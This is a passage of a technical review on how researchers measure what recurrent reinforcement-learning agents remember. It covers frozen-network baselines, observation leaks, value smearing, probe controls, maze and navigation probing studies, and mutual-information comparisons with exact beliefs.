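Two rows of the table provide hardly any evidence about memory. In HigherLower, a card-guessing game, all five agents scored the same, so whatever the recurrent agents stored did not help them. On medium Minesweeper, the agent without memory did as well as the best of the others. A benchmark score is evidence about memory only where the memoryless agent scores lower. Even there, the size of the gap is uncertain in this study, because the memoryless agent started with a learning rate a hundred times lower than the frozen agents did.

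Wang and colleagues report no results for a memoryless agent on their other two groups of tasks. In simulated robot control with either positions or velocities hidden, the frozen LRU earned 95% of the trained LRU's return, and the frozen GRU earned 92% of the trained GRU's. On four image-based games, the frozen LRU scored 0.694 and the trained LRU 0.624, while the frozen GRU scored 0.643 and the trained GRU 0.676. Without a memoryless baseline, it is hard to tell how much memory contributed to these results.

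The frozen agents also had some learned memory. On POPGym, they had two recurrent layers with a trained mixer between them, so training could influence what reached the second layer. When Wang and colleagues froze the mixers too, the mean return fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU. Both were still far above the memoryless agent's return.

The trained network is also sometimes a weak baseline. In additional tests with ParalESN, a network designed to stay random, the frozen version scored 0.98 on the hard pole-balancing task and the trained version scored 0.19. A tie between a frozen and a trained network may therefore mean that training went badly.

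Wang and colleagues list the small range of benchmarks, baselines and ablations as a limitation. They also cite earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed on three tasks that involved counting or accumulating evidence. A random memory is enough for many benchmark tasks, but apparently not all.

### Why a random network keeps a trace

The use of random recurrent networks with a trained readout goes back to the early 2000s and is known as reservoir computing. The LRU is the easiest case to follow. Its update is $h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B o_t$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix and $\Lambda$ multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own fixed number, always smaller than 1 in absolute value. Substituting the rule into itself gives

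$$h_t = B o_t + \Lambda B o_{t-1} + \Lambda^2 B o_{t-2} + \ldots$$

Every past observation is still in this sum, scaled according to its age. Because the entries of $h_t$ fade at different rates, they are differently weighted sums of the same past, and a readout can combine them to recover a particular observation. Suppose that one entry multiplies its old content by 0.9 and another by 0.5, and that only two observations have arrived so far:

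$$h^{(1)} = o_t + 0.9\, o_{t-1}, \qquad h^{(2)} = o_t + 0.5\, o_{t-1}$$

Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 0.4 gives $o_{t-1}$ exactly. Only the subtraction has to be learned. Longer histories require more entries and finer distinctions between them, so the traces of old observations eventually become too small to recover.

How long the signal takes to fade depends on the entries that decay most slowly. After 256 steps, a decay factor of 0.9 per step leaves about two trillionths of the original signal, a factor of 0.99 leaves 8%, and a factor of 0.999 leaves 77%. MemoryChain suits such a network well because the blank observations during the delay add nothing that could obscure the first bit.

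The influence of the starting vector fades in the same way. If two copies of the network start from different vectors and receive the same inputs, the difference between their hidden states after $t$ steps is $\Lambda^t$ times the original difference, so it shrinks to zero. In the long run, the hidden state depends only on the inputs, which is called the echo state property.

A frozen GRU may lack this property. Wang and colleagues construct a GRU with two numbers in its hidden state. One is a fading average of past inputs, and the other settles at a value determined by where it started. A readout can use the first and ignore the second. However, each input's trace in the average halves at every step, so this construction cannot explain how their frozen GRUs recalled a bit after 128 steps.

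An untrained recurrent network tends to keep a decodable trace of its inputs, which is called the reservoir effect. If a frozen network earns the same return as a trained one, the return is not evidence that reward shaped what the memory contains. Because of this effect, untrained networks can also look similar to trained ones in probing tests, such as Memory Maze's, and in tests of how closely an agent's states match those of an exact solver, so both kinds of test need an untrained network for comparison.

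### Information outside the hidden state

An agent can also act on a past event without holding any record of it in its hidden state. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, looked for such cases in simulated robot arms that learned by imitating an expert instead of from reward. In their main task, an early cue shows the arm on which side to grasp an object and in which of two slots to place it. The arm waits, grasps the object, carries it through a second delay and places it. It needs two bits of memory before the grasp, one bit between the grasp and the placement, and none after that. The policy's only internal memory is one of 16 codes, so its contents can be measured in bits.

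Their leak probe is a classifier that receives only raw observations, without the policy's memory. If it can predict a supposedly remembered variable in new episodes, the agent may be reading that variable from the observation. During both delays, the probe predicted the grasp side and the slot at chance level, with accuracies between 46% and 53%. At the moment of the grasp, it identified the side with 99% accuracy because the arm's position reveals the side, and at placement it always identified the slot. Decoding these variables from a policy's hidden state at those moments would therefore be poor evidence of memory.

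A policy can even create a leak through its own movement. One policy held its gripper in slightly different positions depending on the slot. The separation between these positions grew from 0.04 to 2.07 cm while it carried the object, so the arm's position served as a memory of the slot.

Li and colleagues also found three leaks or recording errors in their own tasks. In the first, tiny irregularities in how the gripper touched the object let a classifier predict the object's hidden mass with 79% to 93% accuracy, until the team added sensor noise and changed how the gripper attached. In the second, the arm's resting position depended on the mass. In the third, the camera image arrived one step late, which made some policies appear to solve the task without memory.

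To measure how a leak affects the score, they added one deliberately. During the second delay, they shifted the object's apparent height up or down depending on which slot was correct, on top of 2 mm of sensor noise. They trained 16 policies for each size of shift.

| Shift | Success when acting alone | Policies that choose the slot correctly | Policies whose memory is sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
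| none | 0.59 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| 1 mm | 0.61 | 7 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| 2 mm | 0.83 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| 8 mm | 0.96 | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The last column counts policies whose memory and observation together contained what the task required at every checked step. Larger leaks made the policies much more successful but did not improve their memories. Someone who compared only success rates would have concluded that memory had improved.

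Measuring the memory did not reliably expose the leak either. Li and colleagues expected policies that exploited the leak to store less than the required bit, but a rule based on this expectation and fixed in advance flagged only one of the 96 runs, because the codes had filled with other content. With the 8 mm shift, a policy could also copy the visible leak into its memory, where it looked like a remembered slot. Probing the observation tests for a leak directly, without relying on what the memory contains.

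### Irrelevant history in present decisions

Most benchmarks test agents in the same conditions in which they trained. A memory can then contain material that causes no trouble in the test but changes decisions when conditions are unfamiliar. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, looked for such material with a benchmark of ten games in the style of the Atari. (Two of them also led the frozen-network study, which took its image-based games from this benchmark.)

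Every game has fully and partially observable versions with the same rules, image size and five actions. The fully observable screen shows everything the agent needs. In partially observable Minesweeper, the screen shows information only about the current cell. The benchmark also specifies how far back the agent may need to look. In Breakout, a fixed number of recent frames is enough, so an agent can score well without long-term memory, as the short-window agent does in ForkWorld.

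The paired versions make it possible to separate two effects that the return combines. Memory Bias is the change in return on the fully observable version when an agent gets a memory it does not need. The Observability Gap is the return that the agent with memory then loses when it moves to the partially observable version. Together they give

$$J_{\text{partial, memory}} = J_{\text{full, no memory}} + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}$$

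where $J$ is the expected return. Two of the seven architectures they tested, Gated DeltaNet and a simplified GRU, had nearly the same average return under partial observability, 0.469 and 0.471. Yet Gated DeltaNet's Gap was 0.090 smaller and its Bias 0.091 lower. It coped better with hidden information but lost the advantage through other effects of adding a memory, perhaps because it was harder to train. Bias was negative for all seven architectures.

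To see how past observations affect present decisions, Wang and colleagues calculated how much the Q-values at step $n$ would change if the pixels of an earlier image $o_t$ changed slightly. The influence of that image, as a share of the total over the episode, is

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(\hat{s}_n, a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(\hat{s}_n, a) \rVert_1}$$

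where $\hat{s}_n$ is the memory's output at step $n$. They averaged this over many episodes and called the result the recall density. In a fully observable game, the current image contains everything relevant, so earlier images should have no influence. Instead, images from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial share in every game and for every architecture, although the agents had a connection that bypassed the memory. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. The measure gives shares, so it does not show how large the influence was in absolute terms, and many images with a tiny influence each can add up to a large share.

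They then tested whether this dependence on old images affects later decisions. They recorded episodes, altered something early in each one, and recalculated what the agent would do later. Noise in a single image could change an LRU agent's value estimates and preferred action long after the image had passed. Such noise might only have disrupted the layers that process images, so in a second test they shuffled the first few observations instead. Each image was then familiar and only the order was new, but later decisions still changed, so old observations had in effect corrupted the memory. A transformer, which has no recurrent state, showed the same weakness on a pole-balancing game.

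Because these tests used recorded episodes, they measured changes in decisions rather than lost reward. Wang and colleagues report similar results for partially observable games, but in those games it is harder to tell which changes are errors, because the earlier observations may matter. They suggest that value smearing may help explain the negative Bias, but acknowledge that they have not proved it.

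### Lower bounds and ambiguous failures

Behaviour does set a minimum on what an agent retains, provided that leak probes have ruled out other places for the information. In MemoryChain, suppose that both cues are equally likely and the agent answers wrongly with probability $e$. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, its memory must then carry at least

$$1 + e \log_2 e + (1-e) \log_2 (1-e)$$

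bits about the cue just before it answers. That is one bit for an agent that is always right, 0.53 bits for one that is right 90% of the time, and nothing for one that guesses.

For tasks with several decisions, Li and colleagues calculate the minimum memory needed to reproduce an expert exactly. Two histories with the same current observation can share a memory state only if the expert acts identically after both, now and after every continuation that could follow both. Continuations that could follow only one history don't matter, because their observations are enough to distinguish the two. In a longer version of the memory chain, the agent sees several bits and learns only at the end which one it must report. It must remember all of them throughout the delay, however long, but only one once the question appears.

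Good behaviour does not set an upper limit on how much an agent remembers. In another of their tasks, the object's mass can take up to 512 values, none of which affects the expert's choice of action. Policies that carried at most 0.10 bits during the grasp succeeded in 91% to 99% of trials. Policies with an additional memory that learned to identify the mass carried 4.1 to 6.0 bits more and succeeded in 90% to 97%.

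Failures are also ambiguous, since an agent can fail because it forgot something or because it could not act on what it remembered. In a task where the arm first had to weigh an object, policies that acted on their own chose the correct grasp side only 30% to 32% of the time. When the expert's movements generated the observations instead, the policies' accuracy rose to between 93% and 99%. The policies could remember the weight and use it to choose a side, but they would have appeared to forget it if they had been tested only while acting on their own.

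## Decoding the environment's latent variables from memory

Researchers can probe the hidden state for a latent variable, such as the position of a wall the agent can no longer see, even when that variable doesn't affect the agent's current behavior.

### The procedure

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes. At each step, record the hidden state and the true value of the latent variable. The agent does not observe this value, but the simulator has it.
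2. Freeze the agent's weights. Otherwise, fitting the probe could change what the agent stores.
3. Fit the probe on some of the episodes.
4. Score it on the other episodes, by accuracy for categories or by average error for quantities.

A linear probe predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, $\hat{y}_t = w^\top h_t + b$. For categories, it computes one such sum per category and picks the category with the largest. If the probe predicts well on new episodes, the variable is close to a weighted sum of those entries, and the agent's next layer could compute the same sum.

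A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can recover information that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly, but it can also compute things that the agent never computed. Suppose the hidden state contains the agent's coordinates $x$ and $y$, measured from its starting point. A linear probe recovers both but does badly on the straight-line distance from the start, $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. A small network can predict the distance because it learns to calculate it from the coordinates. So when a nonlinear probe succeeds, the hidden state contains enough information to work out the variable, though the agent may not have computed it. The information may also be present when a linear probe fails.

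### What to compare a score with

A probe can predict a latent variable accurately from the hidden state even if the agent remembers little, because the current observation may reveal the answer. In an invented example, an agent explores a maze whose goal is in either the left or the right half, and a probe predicts the correct half from the hidden state with 90% accuracy. The goal is in view at 76% of the recorded steps, and a guess is right half the time at the other 24%, so a probe that receives only the current observation scores $0.76 + 0.24 \times 0.5 = 0.88$. If the hidden-state probe is also always right when the goal is in view, it is right at only 58% of the steps where the goal is out of view, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. An observation-only probe, like the leak probe of Li and colleagues, measures how much accuracy is possible without memory.

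A probe can also score high because some labels are much more common than others. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probed a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted whether and how the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it. For many squares the answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would be quite accurate. The study therefore used the macro F1 score, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The probes still did far better than the baseline.

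An untrained network with the same architecture and inputs shows how much of a score comes from the reservoir effect. The comparison can be unfair when the inputs are images, because random image layers may scramble an observation before it reaches the memory. Wang and colleagues trained the image layers in their visual tasks but kept the recurrent network frozen. A control built this way isolates the effect of training the memory.

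The probe might also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in language models, where probes predict a word's part of speech from the model's internal vectors. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

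| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it was far better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about what the model's vectors encode. For a navigation agent, a similar control might assign an arbitrary colour to each cell of a fixed maze and train the probe to predict the colour of the agent's current cell.

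*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design because the control gives each word one fixed tag, which favours pure memorisation, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe. This number was stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy was not.

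*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a control probe on the true state but with the targets in random order. This probe can learn nothing that carries over to new episodes, so its error is roughly what a probe would get without any information from the state. The study reports each real probe's error as a percentage of the control probe's error. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one does not measure how much the probe can memorise.

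Researchers can also limit the probe directly. *Grid or Nodes?* (2026) examined FloWM, a network that learns to predict what it will observe and keeps its memory in a grid of cells. The original probe for locating objects had 7.06 million parameters for each object colour, compared with 12.8 million in FloWM. The study added a linear probe with 1,282 parameters that scores each cell using only that cell's features. This probe can find an object only if the memory stores it in the correct cell.

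Splitting the data by episode matters because hidden states at neighbouring steps are often nearly identical, while a maze's layout stays the same for the whole episode. If steps from one episode are in both the training and test data, the probe can simply output the label it learned for that episode. The ForkWorld probe of Yamin and colleagues probably had a similar problem. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drone navigation, fitted its probes on episodes from 250 random seeds and tested them on those from 250 others.

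That study also tested whether an agent's memory gets worse after something else temporarily takes over the controls. A probe fitted on uninterrupted flights may do badly after a takeover because the information is gone, or because the hidden state now holds it in a different form. To distinguish these two cases, the study fitted a new probe on the interrupted flights and compared each probe's score on the kind of flight it was fitted on.

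The timing of an event can sometimes serve as a control. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), pairs of agents with gated recurrent units could learn about each other's state only through messages. A linear probe predicted which of three possible states the other agent was in with an accuracy of 0.334 before any message arrived and 0.999 after two rounds. This makes it very unlikely that the probe was exploiting a regularity in the set-up. However, an untrained network might also keep a trace of the messages, so timing alone cannot show that training shaped the memory.

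### Wall layouts and objects in Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2023) introduces Memory Maze, a benchmark for both measuring agents' return and probing their memory. The agent moves through a random maze with a first-person view and must find coloured objects in a changing order, earning a reward of 1 for each. The layout and object positions stay fixed throughout the episode, so an agent that remembers them can take short routes. The smallest mazes measure 9 by 9 cells and contain three objects, and the largest measure 15 by 15 and contain six.

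Pasukonis and colleagues probed the memories of networks trained to predict images, rather than those of agents trained on reward. For each of these two sizes, they recorded 30,000 episodes of a scripted planner walking to random points. They trained the networks to predict the images in these recordings and then froze the networks' weights. The main network was the recurrent state space model (RSSM), the predictive part of an agent called Dreamer. They trained one version of it with its memory reset every 48 steps and another whose memory carried over from one stretch of training data to the next.

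The probe had four hidden layers of 1,024 units and also received the agent's true position and orientation. It predicted which cells were walls, or where the objects were relative to the agent. The scores cover only the second half of each test episode, when the planner had already explored much of the maze.

| What the probe reads | Walls, 9 × 9 | Walls, 15 × 15 | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
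| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (constant answer) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 4.9 cells | 8.0 cells |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 4.1 cells | 7.5 cells |
| RSSM, memory reset in training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 2.9 cells | 6.3 cells |
| RSSM, memory carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 2.5 cells | 5.8 cells |
| Network trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.5 cells | 3.0 cells |

The 94% for small mazes is less impressive given that a constant answer scores 80.8%, because most cells are the same in every maze. The memory still clearly helps, closing about 62% of the gap between the image-only probe and a perfect score. In the large mazes, it adds less than two points to wall accuracy, but the gain for objects is clearer.

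The last row is for a recurrent network whose memory could also be changed by the probe's training signal. This network scored almost perfectly in the small mazes, which shows that a recurrent network can store their layouts. The RSSM's errors in those mazes may therefore not be due to a lack of storage.

Linear probes did poorly on the walls. They had little chance of doing well, because placing walls on a fixed grid requires combining the agent's position with what it has seen. Accuracy rose as the probe was given more layers, up to four, and hardly changed after that. A four-layer probe on an untrained RSSM barely beat giving the same answer every time, so the probe was not producing the layout by itself. But the untrained RSSM's image layers were also random, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference came from training the memory.

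In separate experiments, Pasukonis and colleagues trained agents on reward. A Dreamer agent that carried its memory over in training scored 33.2 in the smallest mazes, close to the 34.8 of a program that knew the layout. In the largest mazes, it scored 5.6 to the program's 87.7, which fits the drop in the wall scores. IMPALA, which learns without a predictive model, was the best agent in the largest mazes, with a score of 17.7. Pasukonis and colleagues speculate that it keeps task-relevant information for longer because its training does not push it to remember everything, but they did not probe its memory to test this.

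### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) probed agents that learned from reward alone. The agents had to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. They received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start, but no images and no signal when they hit a wall. Their memory was a three-layer LSTM.

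The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never visited. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for an agent with a depth camera. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, or zero if the agent fails to reach the goal.

When Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state from only the most recent observations, performance improved as they lengthened the window, up to about 1,000 steps. The agents had not trained under such a limit, which may exaggerate the effect. But agents trained with a 256-step limit also did worse than those with unlimited memory.

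Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe on the agent's hidden state to predict whether the last action had caused a collision. The probe was 98% accurate, and ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, but if collisions are much rarer than other steps, always answering "no collision" would be more than 50% accurate.

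To look for a map, they trained a nonlinear decoder to predict from the final hidden state which parts of the house were free to walk through. It predicted only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had been, and the test houses were new to both the agent and the decoder. They measured success by intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained LSTM that had followed the same paths.

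The decoded maps were rough, but the decoder could sometimes place a wall the agent had never touched. If the agent had walked along one side of a corridor, for example, the decoder would add a parallel wall on the other side. Some of this must come from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. The decoder for the untrained LSTM could learn the same regularities, so the 20-point difference is better evidence of what the trained memory contributed.

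In their best-known experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained a second blind agent to make the same trips as the first, starting each one with a copy of the first agent's hidden state from when it reached the goal. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%.

This 22-point gap overstates what the memory contributed. The second agent never attempted the trips on which the first had failed, and leaving those out raises the first agent's figure to about 66%. A better comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or with one from an untrained LSTM. Agents given the trained memory beat both by 13 points in efficiency and 4 points in success rate. The untrained memory was no better than the empty one, so the reservoir effect was not enough to help on this task.

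The copied memory was equally useful for the trip back from the goal to the start, which a simple list of moves would not explain. The second agent saved distance mostly by skipping the first agent's detours, but it also took some shortcuts through places where the first agent had not been. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres away from the first agent's. This is little more than one 0.25-metre step, so the new routes cannot have differed much overall.

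The first agent also seemed to forget its detours. A decoder could predict where the agent had been 100 steps earlier to within about 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given hidden states from unrelated episodes. The errors were larger for positions on loops that had led nowhere. Wijmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory keeps only what matters for reaching the goal. They may be right, but a decoder could also guess typical past positions from the agent's current position and goal, and those guesses would be worst for detours too.

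For agents with a depth camera, the untrained memory produced the better map by intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained memory did better when free and blocked space counted equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that an agent with vision can rely on simpler strategies and has less need for a map.

### Past and future positions in ForageWorld

The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) had to keep track of their own position, whereas the blind agents received theirs at every step. In ForageWorld, an agent sees a 9-by-11-cell window of a 96-by-96-cell arena. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food patches run out temporarily, so remembering several of them helps. The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit with 512 numbers.

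Simmons-Edler and colleagues first analysed the agents' behaviour. In a new arena, the agents explored in widening loops and later returned to known food patches by direct routes. A statistical model of 7,978 choices between patches showed that the agents preferred patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more cows, their source of food. They tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. The model explained only a modest share of the variation (pseudo-R² = 0.12), but these preferences suggest that past events influenced the agents' choices.

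They then used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, to decode the agent's position at earlier and later steps from its current hidden state. They could decode positions relative to the starting point better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, and decoding improved during training. Decoding of positions relative to the direction the agent was facing stayed at chance.

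During training, the agents had to output an estimate of their own position as well as earn reward, and this extra objective pushed the hidden state to encode position. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the objective, decoding fell to chance. The agents trained without it did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and they moved around in much the same way. They could therefore forage without a linearly decodable position, though a nonlinear probe might still have decoded it.

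Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the decoding of future positions as evidence of planning, but a hidden state that held only the current position and direction of movement could produce similar results. An agent far to the east of its starting point must have come from further west, and the arena's edge limits how much further east it can go. Their baseline used the average displacement per step, which does not depend on the current position. A stronger test would compare decoding from the hidden state with decoding from the true current position and direction. If the hidden state still did better, it would have to contain more information about the past or the future.

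The data split is another limitation. They fitted the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest, so the test data came from arenas also used for training. The split does avoid testing on the immediate neighbours of training steps, except near the boundary. The shared arenas are also a smaller problem here than they would be for wall maps, because position relative to the start means the same thing in every arena.

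### Chosen targets and unused information

The main objection to probing is that a probe finds only the information the experimenter chose to look for, and that the agent may never use that information (for example, the total number of sounds in the Tiger problem). *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) accepts this objection and describes its probing results as predictive rather than causal.

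Researchers can depend less on their choice of targets by testing many variables. The drone study probed for the aircraft's own motion, the destination, the distances to other aircraft, the next action, and past and future states of the environment. Such a list can still miss the variable that matters. Looking at the hidden state without a fitted probe sometimes helps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studied a Sokoban agent whose hidden state is a stack of grids, or channels, each with one number per square. Individual channels showed how strongly the agent or a box tended to move in a given direction. This information could not have come from a probe, but people still had to recognise what the channels represented.

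Wijmans and colleagues went further than most decoding studies by transferring one agent's memory to a second agent, which showed that the stored information can guide navigation. This does not show that the first agent used the information that way, because it had already finished its trip and the second agent was trained separately to use the memory.

*ALER* (2026) also looked for a link to behaviour, by comparing probe accuracy with task success. Its agent had a learned memory and was tested in a T-maze where extra rules, such as inverting the cue, can change the correct turn. With three rules, probes decoded the original cue from one of the agent's internal vectors with 98% accuracy, but the required turn with only 70%. The agent had kept the cue but often had not determined the correct turn from it. For probes fitted and tested only on successful episodes, accuracy for the required turn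 rose to 87%.

In a successful episode, the agent always takes the required turn, so a probe that only detects which way the agent is about to turn would score well. A high score on these episodes therefore doesn't show that the agent succeeded because its memory held the right answer.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) measures reward and probe accuracy on the same training runs, after checking with supervised training that the network can represent the hidden state. This distinguishes an agent that never learned to track the state from one that tracks it but still acts badly. The recurrent agents in ForkWorld seem to have tracked the domain but still acted badly.

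These comparisons do not change the agent's memory, so they can only show that its contents are correlated with the agent's behaviour. To test whether the agent uses the decoded information, an experimenter could edit the hidden state along the direction given by a linear probe's weights $w$.

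## Comparing memory with the exact belief

When a probe can't decode the true state from an agent's memory, the agent may have forgotten it, or its history may never have contained the information. After one sound in the Tiger problem, no agent can correctly guess the tiger's side more than 85% of the time. After one "left" and one "right", the limit is 50%. If the experimenter knows the task's probabilities, the exact belief is a fairer target for the probe, because it is the most an ideal observer could know from the same history, including how uncertain to be.

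Comparing memory with the exact belief also distinguishes memories from which a probe can predict the true state equally well. Suppose one Tiger agent remembers only the latest sound and another holds the exact belief. After two sounds, a guess based on the latest one is right 85% of the time. A guess based on the belief is right 97% of the time if the sounds agree, which happens in 74.5% of rounds, and 50% of the time if they don't, so it is also right 85% of the time overall. But only the second agent can tell when it should open a door and when it should keep listening.

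### Estimating shared information

Lambrechts and colleagues compared hidden states with beliefs by estimating their mutual information, the number of bits that one provides about the other. Applying a reversible function to the hidden state does not change this number, so the measure suits a memory whose entries have no predefined meanings.

Mutual information is hard to calculate directly for long vectors, so they trained a separate neural network to estimate it. This network, $\Phi$, takes a hidden state $h$ and a belief $b$ and returns a single score. Some of its inputs are genuine pairs, in which $h$ and $b$ come from the same history, and others are shuffled pairs. For any such network,

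$$I(h;b) \geq E_{\text{genuine}}[\Phi(h,b)] - \ln E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{\Phi(h,b)}\big]$$

Training maximizes the right-hand side by giving genuine pairs high scores and shuffled pairs low ones. Dividing the result by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits.

Suppose the belief has $n$ equally likely values and the hidden state always identifies the right one. The best $\Phi$ gives $\ln n$ to matching pairs and a very negative score to all others. The first term is then $\ln n$. One shuffled pair in $n$ matches by chance, so the average of $e^\Phi$ over shuffled pairs is $n/n = 1$, and its logarithm is zero. The bound therefore equals $\ln n$, which is the true value.

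The guarantee holds for exact averages, but the method averages over 10,000 sampled pairs, the same ones it used to train $\Phi$, so overfitting can push an estimate above the true value. A low estimate does not necessarily mean that the hidden state contains little information about the belief. If every history leads to a different hidden state, however small the differences, the hidden state identifies the history and therefore the belief. The true mutual information is then at its maximum, even for an untrained network. The estimate reflects how much of this information a network of moderate size can extract.

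### Beliefs made of particles

For tasks with continuous positions, Lambrechts and colleagues used a particle filter, which works with a large sample of possible states, called particles. At each step, the filter moves every particle at random according to the transition rule and weights it by the probability of the actual observation given that state. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

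In the row of four cells that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, 1,000 particles would on average be distributed as 67, 300, 333 and 300 after the first step east. The agent does not see the goal, so the 333 particles in the goal cell get zero weight. The next draw gives about 100, 450, 0 and 450, which matches the exact belief apart from sampling error. To estimate mutual information with such beliefs, Lambrechts and colleagues had $\Phi$ sum features of the individual particles, so that the order of the particles made no difference.

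### Five kinds of memory in mazes and on a mountain

Lambrechts and colleagues trained agents with five kinds of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit, and two bistable cells designed for long-lasting memory. All the agents learned Q-values by Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent method, with four training runs for each combination of cell and task.

Three of the tasks were T-mazes, with corridors of length 50, 100 and 50. In the third, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. The other two tasks were versions of Mountain Hike, in which the agent walks toward a mountain top, observes only a noisy reading of its altitude, and loses more reward the lower it is. In the varying version, the agent also starts facing one of four directions, which it cannot observe.

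At intervals during training, they estimated the return and the mutual information. Both rose in all five tasks, and they were correlated:

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, length 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

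These figures pool all five cells. For individual cells, the linear correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.93. The LSTM had difficulty earning a high return in the mazes, and its hidden states also contained less information about the belief.

For the deterministic mazes, the entropy of the belief sets a maximum for the estimates. An optimal agent in the shorter maze passes through 51 positions, and there are two possible layouts, so the belief has 102 equally likely values and an entropy of $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached an estimated 6.5 bits. In the longer maze, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

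The highest correlation comes from a deterministic maze, where the agent sees the layout at the start and can work out its position from its own moves. The belief therefore always assigns a probability of 1 to the true state, so comparing the memory with the belief is the same as decoding the true state. Only the maze with random moves and the two mountain tasks test whether the memory reflects uncertainty, and the linear correlations in those tasks were between 0.55 and 0.60.

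The correlations are also weak evidence that a more belief-like memory causes a higher return. They include measurements from throughout training, and any two quantities that improve with training will be correlated. The agent's behaviour also affects how much information about the belief there is to find. An early policy that keeps hitting the wall at the start of the maze meets only two states, so its belief has an entropy of at most one bit. As the agent learns to walk down the corridor, its return and the entropy of its beliefs rise together.

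Another experiment with the GRU avoids this problem. Lambrechts and colleagues trained the agent as before but measured mutual information on histories from policies that acted randomly to varying degrees, including a fully random one. Under the fully random policy, the beliefs have the same distribution at every stage of training. The estimated information still rose during training, although it was lower than on the agent's own histories. This rise is better evidence that training changed the memory itself.

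Their experiments with irrelevant drifting variables need a similar check. The estimated information about these variables fell during training, but shorter episodes could explain part of the fall, since a better policy ends the episode sooner and gives the random walk less time to spread out. The decline in the T-maze continued long after the policy had become optimal, so episode length cannot explain all of it. One of the bistable cells, however, did not discard the irrelevant information in the maze, and with four irrelevant variables it neither gained information about the maze nor learned to earn a high return.

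### Whether optimal return takes five bits

No agent in the shorter maze reached the maximum return with less than 5 bits of estimated information about the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues found the same threshold in the longer maze and called this amount "necessary" for an optimal policy. In the maze with random moves, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits.

In Bakker's T-maze, however, an optimal agent has to remember only the direction on the sign. The formal definition in the appendix to their paper confirms that the argument applies to their version, which has four observations: "up" or "down" at the start, "corridor" along the way and "junction" at the end. An agent whose hidden state contains only the remembered direction and the current observation has about 1.3 bits of information about the belief in the shorter maze, which is enough for the maximum return.

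Five bits are enough to identify the layout and narrow the position down to about three cells. The extra information probably comes from the training objective, because Q-values in the corridor depend on the distance to the goal. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary than the optimal policy does. They also found that information about the relevant variables kept increasing after the policy became optimal.

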